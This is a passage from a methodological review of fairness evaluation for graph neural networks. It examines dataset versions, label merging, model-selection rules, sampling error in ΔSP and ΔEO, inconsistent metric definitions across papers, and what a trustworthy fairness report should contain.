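Loveland and Koutra complain that the published Pokec graphs give labels and sensitive attributes for only about 1% of users, and that the rest cannot be recovered. In Pokec-z, which has 67,797 users, 1% would be about 680, close to the 500 labels that Dai and Wang used for training. Sasaki's counts imply that about 10% of users, or 6,700 in Pokec-z, have both a label and a sensitive attribute. Dai and Wang tested on half of such users, so if the counts apply to their version of the dataset, they computed ΔSP on about 3,400 people.

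Descriptions of the data have also changed between papers. *Fairness-Aware Graph Representation Learning with Limited Demographic Information* (2025) describes the edges in NBA as joining players with similar performance, but the edges are Twitter links. *Mitigating topology biases in Graph Diffusion via Counterfactual Intervention* (2026) gives the sensitive attribute of NBA as race instead of nationality.

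The label in Bail is also confusing. Every defendant in the data was released, so "bail or no bail" cannot be the court's decision. Agarwal and colleagues use the phrase to mean whether a defendant is unlikely or likely to commit a violent crime if released, while *Mitigating Bias in Graph Hyperdimensional Computing* (2025) describes the label as whether the defendant reoffended. If 1 means "reoffended", ΔEO compares how often the model correctly flags reoffenders of each race, and a higher rate is no advantage to the group that has it.

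### Merged labels and convenient groups

Pokec users work in many fields, but ΔSP in its usual form needs two classes. *FairGP* describes the common solution, which keeps classes 0 and 1 and relabels every higher class as 1. A positive prediction then means "any field except field 0". Qian and colleagues object that this oversimplifies the data. It also removes most of the meaning from the fairness scores, since nobody gains from a positive prediction. A ΔSP of 5 on Pokec shows that predictions depend on region, whereas the same score for loan approvals would mean that one group is approved less often.

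The sensitive attribute can be just as arbitrary. Loveland and Koutra criticise the use of a node's degree as a sensitive attribute in networks of Wikipedia pages, because nobody has suffered discrimination for it. For link prediction on citation networks, *FairProp* (2026) follows a convention in the field and groups papers by whether their research topic has an odd or even number. Such groups can be used to test whether an algorithm satisfies a fairness formula, although a gap between them harms no one.

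Studies using Pokec take either region or gender as the sensitive attribute. Nearly all friendships in the dataset are between users from the same region, but the same is not true for gender. *FairProp* uses gender, Dai and Wang use region, and *FairGE* (2026) reports results for separate region and gender versions.

### Edited graphs and new Twitter networks

Qian and colleagues wanted datasets where the edges improve accuracy and also increase bias. On their edited versions of the tabular datasets, the GCN beat the MLP by 11 points of accuracy on German, 4 on Bail and 6 on Credit. The GCN's ΔSP was also far higher on all three. Since the editing relied on the test labels, these graphs are better suited to comparing methods than to estimating how useful a graph is in practice.

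Qian and colleagues also collected two networks from Twitter, where edges are follows and a node's features summarise the user's tweets. Sport is the network of athletes whose unequal base rates dominate its ΔSP. Occupation has 6,951 users who work in computer science or psychology, grouped by gender. To find them, Qian and colleagues started from random users, added their followers, and repeated this for up to six layers.

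About 95% of the edges in Occupation join people in the same field, and 62% join people of the same gender. The edges are therefore informative, although the benefit of using them was modest.

| Model on Occupation | Accuracy | ΔSP | ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 78.6 | 21.4 | 13.1 |
| GCN | 81.7 | 25.2 | 16.0 |
| FairGNN | 80.9 | 22.8 | 14.9 |
| NIFTY | 78.1 | 20.9 | 17.5 |

Some of this gap comes from the labels, since 49% of the men but 16% of the women work in computer science. Even a perfect classifier would have a ΔSP of 33.5. Judging by their accuracy and F1, the MLP should have a ΔSP of about 15 and the GCN about 18.5 if each made errors at the same rates for both genders. Both models are well above these values, so they rely on gender or a proxy for it. But the 3.8 points that the edges added to ΔSP are about what the GCN's better accuracy would add. The three-point rise in ΔEO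 is clearer evidence that the edges made the model less fair.

Other replacements include the three datasets by Loveland and Koutra and two co-author networks from *A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning* (2024). Different versions of new datasets can appear as quickly as they did for the old ones. Loveland and Koutra group the crowdworkers in Tolokers by language, but *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) groups them by education and reports a ΔSP of 9.0 for a GCN.

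### Three knowledge graphs

Sasaki considered the existing datasets too small and too alike, and built larger ones from YAGO, DBpedia and Wikidata. These are knowledge graphs, public databases that store facts as links between entities. The method has three steps:

1. Extract every entity that is a human.
2. Extract each person's profile and the relationships between people, such as parent and child or siblings.
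3. Make each person a node, with a feature for every possible profile entry that is 1 if it applies and 0 if not, and turn every relationship into an edge.

In YAGO and DBpedia, the model predicts whether someone works in politics, government, education and academia or in arts and entertainment, and the groups are Western and non-Western nationalities. In Wikidata, it predicts who is a politician, and the groups are women and men.

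Sasaki ran eight methods, including GNNs without any fairness method, on four types of GNN with three rules for when to stop training, and computed the correlation between accuracy and unfairness across all combinations. On the knowledge graphs, the correlation between accuracy and ΔEO was between 0.65 and 0.84, so more accurate models tended to be less fair. It was 0.45 and 0.62 on the smaller Pokec graphs, and between −0.52 and 0.13 on Credit, Bail and the full-size Pokec graphs. Sasaki concludes that the trade-off is clearer on knowledge graphs, and that careful choices can often improve fairness on the older datasets without losing accuracy.

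The published label counts allow a check on where the trade-off comes from. The last two columns give the scores of a plain GCN.

| Graph | People | People with label and group | ΔSP of a perfect classifier | Accuracy if everyone gets the more common label | Accuracy, GCN | ΔSP, GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YAGO | 127,752 | 57,200 | 2.1 | 51.9 | 69.9 | 24.4 |
| DBpedia | 152,035 | 3,257 | 12.5 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 10.0 |
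| Wikidata | 1,108,347 | 85,725 | 55.7 | 66.8 | 67.1 | 2.0 |

On Wikidata, 77% of the labelled men and 21% of the labelled women are politicians. The GCN had a small ΔSP because it was barely more accurate than predicting that everyone is a politician. FairSIN, a method meant to improve fairness, reached an accuracy of 73.0 and a ΔSP of 21.1. As with Sport, the unequal base rates explain much of this trade-off between accuracy and ΔSP.

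On DBpedia, none of the methods in this comparison did as well as giving everyone the more common label. These scores are weak evidence for any conclusion, especially as the test set is a fifth of 3,257 people, or only about 650.

YAGO is the most useful of the three. The GCN was 18 points better than the simple guess, and its ΔSP was more than ten times what the base rates explain. FairDrop, which removes some of the edges within groups, halved ΔSP to 12.5 but lowered accuracy by eight points.

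It is unclear how much the edges contribute, because Sasaki did not include an MLP. There are few edges per person. Sasaki's edge counts for Pokec include each link twice and a link from every user to themselves. If the same holds for the knowledge graphs, the average person in YAGO has fewer than two neighbours. The features could account for most of the gap.

### The older datasets in 2026

Authors who still use German, Bail and Credit tend to call them standard or commonly used and seldom defend them on their merits. *Testing Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), a research plan, repeats Qian and colleagues' objection to similarity graphs but keeps German and Credit alongside synthetic data.

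Two arguments support using the German credit graph. Some companies link customers by similar behaviour, so a similarity graph is a realistic input for their models. German is also a demanding test of whether a GNN can discount edges that follow gender but not credit risk. For either argument, the GNN must be compared with an MLP to show whether it does any better than a model without edges.

The choice of datasets in fairness papers is changing slowly. Seven papers from 2026 all use Pokec: *FairProp*, *FairGE*, *FairGU*, *Mitigating topology biases in Graph Diffusion via Counterfactual Intervention*, *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and colleagues), Zhu and colleagues' paper on GradDist, and a paper by Oldenburg and colleagues. All except *FairGU* also use at least one of German, Bail and Credit. Zhu and colleagues add graphs from Qian and colleagues'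 synthetic generator.

Pérez-Peralta and colleagues compared graph models with methods that use only the node features, and averaged the scores over all their datasets. The MLP had an accuracy of 67.4 and a ΔSP of 8.5, and the GCN had 66.4 and 8.6. The best of their own fairness-aware GNNs had 70.2 and 6.0. Reweighting, a 2009 method that ignores the edges and gives some combinations of group and label more weight in training, had 70.3 and 5.2.

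## How scores vary with model selection, sampling and the choice of metric

Two researchers can report very different fairness gaps for the same method on the same version of a dataset if they stop training at different points, test the model on different people, or calculate the gap differently.

### Choosing the epoch to report

A network's predictions change with each epoch, or pass over the training data, but researchers report scores from only one. They choose that epoch using validation nodes, a labelled set kept apart from the training and test nodes. In ordinary classification they take the epoch with the best validation accuracy or the lowest validation loss, the error that training minimises. Fairness researchers also want a small fairness gap, but they have no agreed way to weigh it against accuracy.

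Qian and colleagues found three rules in published code:

- The threshold rule, from the code for FairGNN, discards epochs whose accuracy and AUC are below preset minimums and takes the remaining epoch with the smallest gaps.
- The loss rule, from the code for NIFTY, takes the epoch with the lowest validation loss.
- The AUC rule takes the epoch with the highest validation AUC. Agarwal and colleagues used it for FairGNN when they compared it with NIFTY, so they chose epochs for their own method by one rule and for its competitor by another.

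Qian and colleagues ran NIFTY on the German dataset and applied each rule. Every accuracy is a whole number of clients divided by 250, so each row seems to describe one training run.

| Rule | Accuracy | ΔSP | ΔEO | Clients approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 69.2 | 2.58 | 0.63 | 95% |
| Loss | 69.2 | 8.16 | 4.62 | 86% |
| AUC | 61.6 | 5.55 | 1.02 | 52% |

The last column is calculated from the published accuracy and F1, assuming that 70% of the test clients are good risks, as in the whole dataset. The threshold rule and the loss rule gave the same accuracy, but ΔSP was three times as large under the loss rule. This is partly because the model selected by the threshold rule refused only about a dozen of the 250 clients, which limits how far acceptance rates can differ between groups.

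The ranking of the selection rules by ΔSP also changed between runs. When Qian and colleagues reran NIFTY on German, ΔSP was 1.67 under the threshold rule, 1.09 under the loss rule and 6.86 under the AUC rule. The loss rule, which had given the largest gap, now gave the smallest, and this time its model approved 94% of clients.

They use their proposed unified rule to compare MLPs and GNNs. It selects the epoch with the smallest sum of ΔSP and ΔEO among those that reach at least 90% of the best validation scores. Their algorithm starts at 95% and lowers the threshold one point at a time without stopping early, so apart from ties the result is the same as starting at 90%. The table gives ΔSP on the test nodes under all four rules.

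| Method and dataset | Threshold | Loss | AUC | Unified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairGNN, Pokec-z | 1.15 | 1.02 | 1.34 | 0.84 |
| FairGNN, Pokec-n | 8.08 | 8.11 | 8.98 | 8.08 |
| FairGNN, NBA | 1.78 | 6.98 | 0.00 | 1.42 |
| NIFTY, German | 1.67 | 1.09 | 6.86 | 1.47 |
| NIFTY, Bail | 4.85 | 4.77 | 2.06 | 4.88 |
| NIFTY, Credit | 10.08 | 8.76 | 13.31 | 8.72 |

The choice of model-selection rule changed scores by at most one point on the Pokec networks, but by three to seven points on the other datasets. The AUC rule gave the highest or lowest score in every row. Because AUC does not depend on the classification threshold, FairGNN could get a gap of 0 on NBA even though it identified no high earners. On Credit, accuracy was 60.4 under the AUC rule and 74.7 under the unified rule.

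The unified rule makes comparisons between methods fairer, but it requires the sensitive attribute of the validation nodes. Its 10% tolerance and equal weighting of ΔSP and ΔEO are value judgements. When labels are imbalanced, the rule also favours models that give everyone the same prediction, as the MLP apparently did on Credit.

Pérez-Peralta and colleagues tried 200 settings for each model and kept the one with the highest validation accuracy among those with a ΔSP below 20 points. They acknowledge that this procedure may have caused some of the worst scores among the methods they compared with their own.

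### Backbones and stopping rules

A fairness method usually works on top of an ordinary GNN, called its backbone. Sasaki's benchmark also measured how much the backbone and the stopping rule matter. The three rules were to stop at the highest accuracy, the highest F1, or the highest value of accuracy plus F1 minus half the sum of ΔSP and ΔEO. Under the last rule, one more point of accuracy offsets two more points of ΔSP.

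The next table uses Shapley values to divide the variation in the scores among the three choices. A Shapley value averages a choice's contribution over every order in which the choices can be added.

| Graphs | Score | Fairness method | Backbone | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit and Bail | Accuracy | 53.9% | 43.7% | 2.4% |
| | ΔSP | 55.1% | 6.5% | 38.4% |
| | ΔEO | 12.3% | 39.2% | 48.5% |
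| Pokec networks | Accuracy | 78.0% | 14.6% | 7.4% |
| | ΔSP | 84.4% | 0.9% | 14.7% |
| | ΔEO | 69.1% | 1.1% | 29.7% |
| Knowledge graphs | Accuracy | 46.6% | 9.3% | 44.2% |
| | ΔSP | 48.5% | 4.0% | 47.4% |
| | ΔEO | 48.3% | 2.3% | 49.5% |

On the knowledge graphs, the stopping rule accounts for about as much of the variation in ΔSP as the fairness method does. On Credit and Bail, it accounts for four times as much of the variation in ΔEO as the fairness method. The backbone mainly affects accuracy, but it also matters for ΔEO on Credit and Bail. The shares for the stopping rule, fairness method and backbone add up to 100%, so they don't show how much random variation there is.

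Sasaki also reports the relative change in each method's scores when the stopping rule changes, but these figures are hard to use because they become very large when the starting score is close to zero. For FairGNN on the knowledge graphs, the standard deviation of the change in ΔSP is 5,924%, probably because FairGNN's ΔSP on Wikidata was only 0.2 points under one of the rules. A rise from 0.2 to 12 points is a 60-fold increase, while adding 12 points to a gap of 20 is an increase of 60%.

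### How much of a gap is chance

Suppose a test set has 50 people from each of two groups, and a model gives everyone a positive prediction with a probability of one half, whatever their group. The standard error of the difference between the groups' rates, meaning its typical distance from the true value, is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{r_0(1-r_0)}{n_0}+\frac{r_1(1-r_1)}{n_1}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.25}{50}+\frac{0.25}{50}} = 0.10$$

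where n₀ and n₁ are the group sizes. The measured difference is therefore typically about 10 points too high or too low. ΔSP is the absolute value of this difference, and the absolute value of a normal variable with mean 0 averages √(2/π), or about 0.8, times its standard deviation. A perfectly fair model would therefore have an average ΔSP of about 8 points, and one test set in 20 would give it more than 19. The distortion fades as the real gap grows. If the true gap is 10 points, ΔSP averages 11.7.

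For two equal groups and a positive rate of one half, the standard error is 1/√N, where N is the number of test nodes. Reducing it from 10 points to 2.5 takes 1,600 test nodes. With unequal groups, the size of the smaller one matters most. The table applies the formula to test sets from the studies in this section, again with a positive rate of one half. (With a rate of 10% or 90%, the last two columns would be 40% lower.)

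| Test set | Test nodes | Smaller group | Standard error, points | Average ΔSP of a fair model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBA, 2024 audit | 71 | about 19 | 13.4 | 10.7 |
| NBA, 2026 comparison | 101 | 26 | 11.4 | 9.1 |
| German by age, 2026 comparison | 250 | about 37 | 8.9 | 7.1 |
| DBpedia | 651 | about 311 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| Pokec-z, smaller version | 1,915 | about 703 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Credit | 7,500 | about 671 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

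Qian and colleagues conducted the 2024 audit, and their published accuracies are consistent with a test set of 71 players (69.01%, for example, is 49 out of 71). Pérez-Peralta and colleagues conducted the 2026 comparison. On the NBA and German datasets, a ΔSP of one or five points gives no evidence about whether a model is fair.

Two models tested on the same people share much of their sampling error, so the difference between their scores can be more certain than either score.

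### Linked nodes

The formula assumes that test nodes are independent, but linked people are not. Suppose the 100 people in the example form circles of five friends, each circle within a single group. If the predictions for any two friends have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of each group's rate triples (1 + 4·0.5 = 3). The standard error then rises from 10 points to 17, and the average ΔSP of a fair model rises from 8 to 14.

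If each circle included people from both groups, a shared error would move both groups' rates in the same direction and partly cancel in the difference. The formula is therefore most misleading when sensitive homophily is high, as it is for region in Pokec.

### What the reported spreads measure

Many researchers train a model five times with different random seeds, which change the network's initial weights, and report the average and the spread. If the test nodes stay the same, any sampling error from the choice of those nodes affects all five runs. Using more seeds then gives a more precise estimate of the gap on those nodes, but not of the gap in the population.

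Qian and colleagues used five seeds to account for differences in initialisation, and their GCN had a ΔSP of 2.03 ± 0.86 on NBA. The test set has about 19 foreign players, so one changed prediction for a foreign player would move ΔSP by about five points, much more than the reported ± 0.86.

New random splits capture more of the uncertainty, but readers need to know what the number after "±" is. Sasaki used five splits but printed variances instead of standard deviations. On the smaller Pokec-n graph, a plain GCN has an accuracy of 66.53 ± 0.02 and a ΔSP of 7.89 ± 0.04. With about 1,240 test users, chance alone should make accuracy vary by about 1.3 points between splits, not 0.02. The printed values make sense if they are variances of fractions, multiplied by 100, which would make the standard deviations 1.4 points for accuracy and 2 points for ΔSP. By the same conversion, the GCN's ΔSP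 of 10.02 ± 1.51 on DBpedia has a standard deviation of 12 points.

Pérez-Peralta and colleagues took the main figure for each result from one final run on the test set, and the spread from five-fold cross-validation on the other 75% of the data, where each fold in turn serves as the test set. For example, they report a ΔSP of 0.00 ± 8.96 for a GCN on NBA. Each fold has about 60 players, so chance alone would give the ΔSP of a fair model a standard deviation of about 9 points across folds. The median spread of the 28 models they tested on NBA is 7 points. They concede that the error bars prevent them from claiming state-of-the-art results.

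Choosing a model for its small validation gap also biases that gap downward. If 20 perfectly fair models made independent predictions on a validation set of 100 people, the lowest ΔSP among them would be about 0.6 points, but that model's ΔSP on another 100 people would still average 8 points. The effect is weaker in practice because successive epochs of one network make similar predictions, but it is one reason a small validation gap may not carry over to the test set.

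Researchers can avoid part of the problem by averaging the signed gaps before taking the absolute value. If women are ahead by 8, 10 and 2 points on three splits and behind by 6 and 9 points on two others, ΔSP averages 7 points, but the signed gap averages 1 point.

### Metrics and datasets that disagree

*DHG-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 hypergraph neural networks. In a hypergraph, one edge can join any number of nodes, such as all the people who co-wrote a paper. The benchmark measured ΔSP and ΔEO on German, Bail and Credit, and no network was consistently the fairest. HCHA had the smallest gaps of all the hypergraph networks on Credit, but the second-largest ΔSP and the third-largest ΔEO on German.

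HCHA's weak result on German is better established than its win on Credit. On Credit, the 11 networks that could run had a ΔSP between 3.6 and 5.7, with standard deviations of about two to three points, so a different network could easily win on another set of splits. On German, HCHA's ΔSP was 9.4, while 11 of the 17 networks scored between 2.3 and 6.4. A fair model that approved 70% of clients in German would have an average ΔSP of about 5 by chance, so most of the networks' scores are hard to distinguish from a fair model's.

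On Bail, HNHN had the smallest ΔSP of the 17 networks but one of the largest values of ΔEO, because the base rates are unequal. A classifier with HNHN's accuracy of 90.8% that was equally likely to be wrong about anyone would have a ΔSP of 6.1. HNHN had 6.0, so its errors alone would produce its advantage on ΔSP.

Even the MLP, the simplest model, scored differently in the audit by Qian and colleagues than in the benchmark by Li and colleagues (see table).

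| Dataset | Accuracy, audit | ΔSP, audit | Accuracy, hypergraph benchmark | ΔSP, hypergraph benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 71.4 | 7.25 ± 6.35 | 67.7 | 1.78 ± 1.30 |
| Bail | 88.1 | 0.76 ± 0.54 | 89.4 | 6.16 ± 0.93 |
| Credit | 76.9 | 2.26 ± 4.51 | 79.7 | 3.43 ± 0.83 |

Chance probably doesn't explain the difference between the benchmark's 6.16 and the audit's much lower figure on Bail, because the test set has about 4,700 defendants. The benchmark's figure is about what the base rates predict. The unified selection rule may have produced the audit's lower figure, since it selects the epoch with the smallest gaps.

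The same metric name can also refer to different quantities. Li and colleagues call their second metric equalized odds, but their formula compares only true positive rates, which makes it ΔEO. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues also report equalized odds, but their figures seem to be differences in precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct. Two of their models gave every player in the NBA test set a positive prediction. Such a model has a true positive rate and a false positive rate of 100% in both groups, so its equalized odds gap must be 0, but the table lists 4.97. This matches the precision gap, because the precision of such a model equals the share of high earners in each group, which is 11 of 26 for foreign players and 28 of 75 for US players. The precision gap also matches the published figures for other models, including the MLP.

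Five of the 28 models gave all 101 players the same prediction, so they had perfect scores for both statistical parity and individual fairness. When researchers average such scores over several datasets, these failures improve a model's overall fairness score.

### Simple methods as a yardstick

Merchant and Castillo (2023), in *Disparity, Inequality, and Accuracy Tradeoffs in Graph Neural Networks for Node Classification*, argue that results from different papers are hard to compare because methods optimise different measures of fairness, researchers tune their models differently, and software libraries can affect the scores. They therefore tested several methods in a common set-up with four datasets and three GNNs. No method offered the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness in every case.

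PostProcess picks a random fraction γ of the minority members to whom the model gave a negative prediction and changes their predictions to positive. If the minority's positive rate is r, it becomes r + γ(1 − r). For example, if a model approves loans for 40% of the minority and 50% of the majority, approving one in six of the refused minority applicants closes the gap. The method doesn't change the model, and two identical applicants can get different decisions by chance. It also widens the gap if the minority already had the higher positive rate. A more complicated method that lowers ΔSP should at least lose less accuracy than PostProcess.

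Other simple methods also do well. Sasaki tested undersampling, which balances the training data by leaving some of it out. On the smaller Pokec-n graph, it had about the same accuracy as a plain GCN (66.6 against 66.5) and less than half its ΔSP (3.7 against 7.9). Two specialised methods, NIFTY and FairSIN, had a ΔSP of 9.4 and 8.0, no better than the plain GCN. On Pokec-z, undersampling cut ΔSP from 7.1 to 1.8 but lowered accuracy by 3.5 points.

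In the table of averages from Pérez-Peralta and colleagues, undersampling has the lowest ΔSP, 3.7, and the best of their models has 4.7, although they write that their models take the top three places for statistical parity. They also combine accuracy and ΔSP into one number, the distance from a model with perfect accuracy and a ΔSP of zero. Reweighting has the shortest distance, 30.5, but their best model has 30.7, and this difference is too small to rank the two.

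### What a trustworthy report contains

Most of the checks in this section would have been unnecessary if the authors had published a few more numbers. A report of a fairness score that others can rely on would contain:

- the version of the graph, the definition of the groups, and the number of test nodes for each combination of group and label
- the numbers of correct and incorrect predictions of each kind in each group, from which readers can calculate any group measure, see which group is ahead and notice a model that treats everyone the same
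- the rule for choosing epochs and settings, fixed in advance and identical for all methods, with the scores under at least one other rule
- signed gaps from several random splits, and a statement of whether the spread is a standard deviation, a variance or a standard error
- the scores of an MLP, of a constant prediction and of a simple correction such as reweighting, on the same splits
- separate results for each dataset.

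Pérez-Peralta and colleagues report a ΔSP of 0.05 ± 7.15 percentage points for an MLP on NBA. The accuracy, F1 and gaps in the same row imply that the model predicted a high salary for 26 of 75 US players and 9 of 26 foreign players. These included 13 of the 28 US high earners and 6 of the 11 foreign ones. With one more positive prediction for a foreign player, ΔSP would have been 3.8. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two groups' positive prediction rates is about ±21 points.
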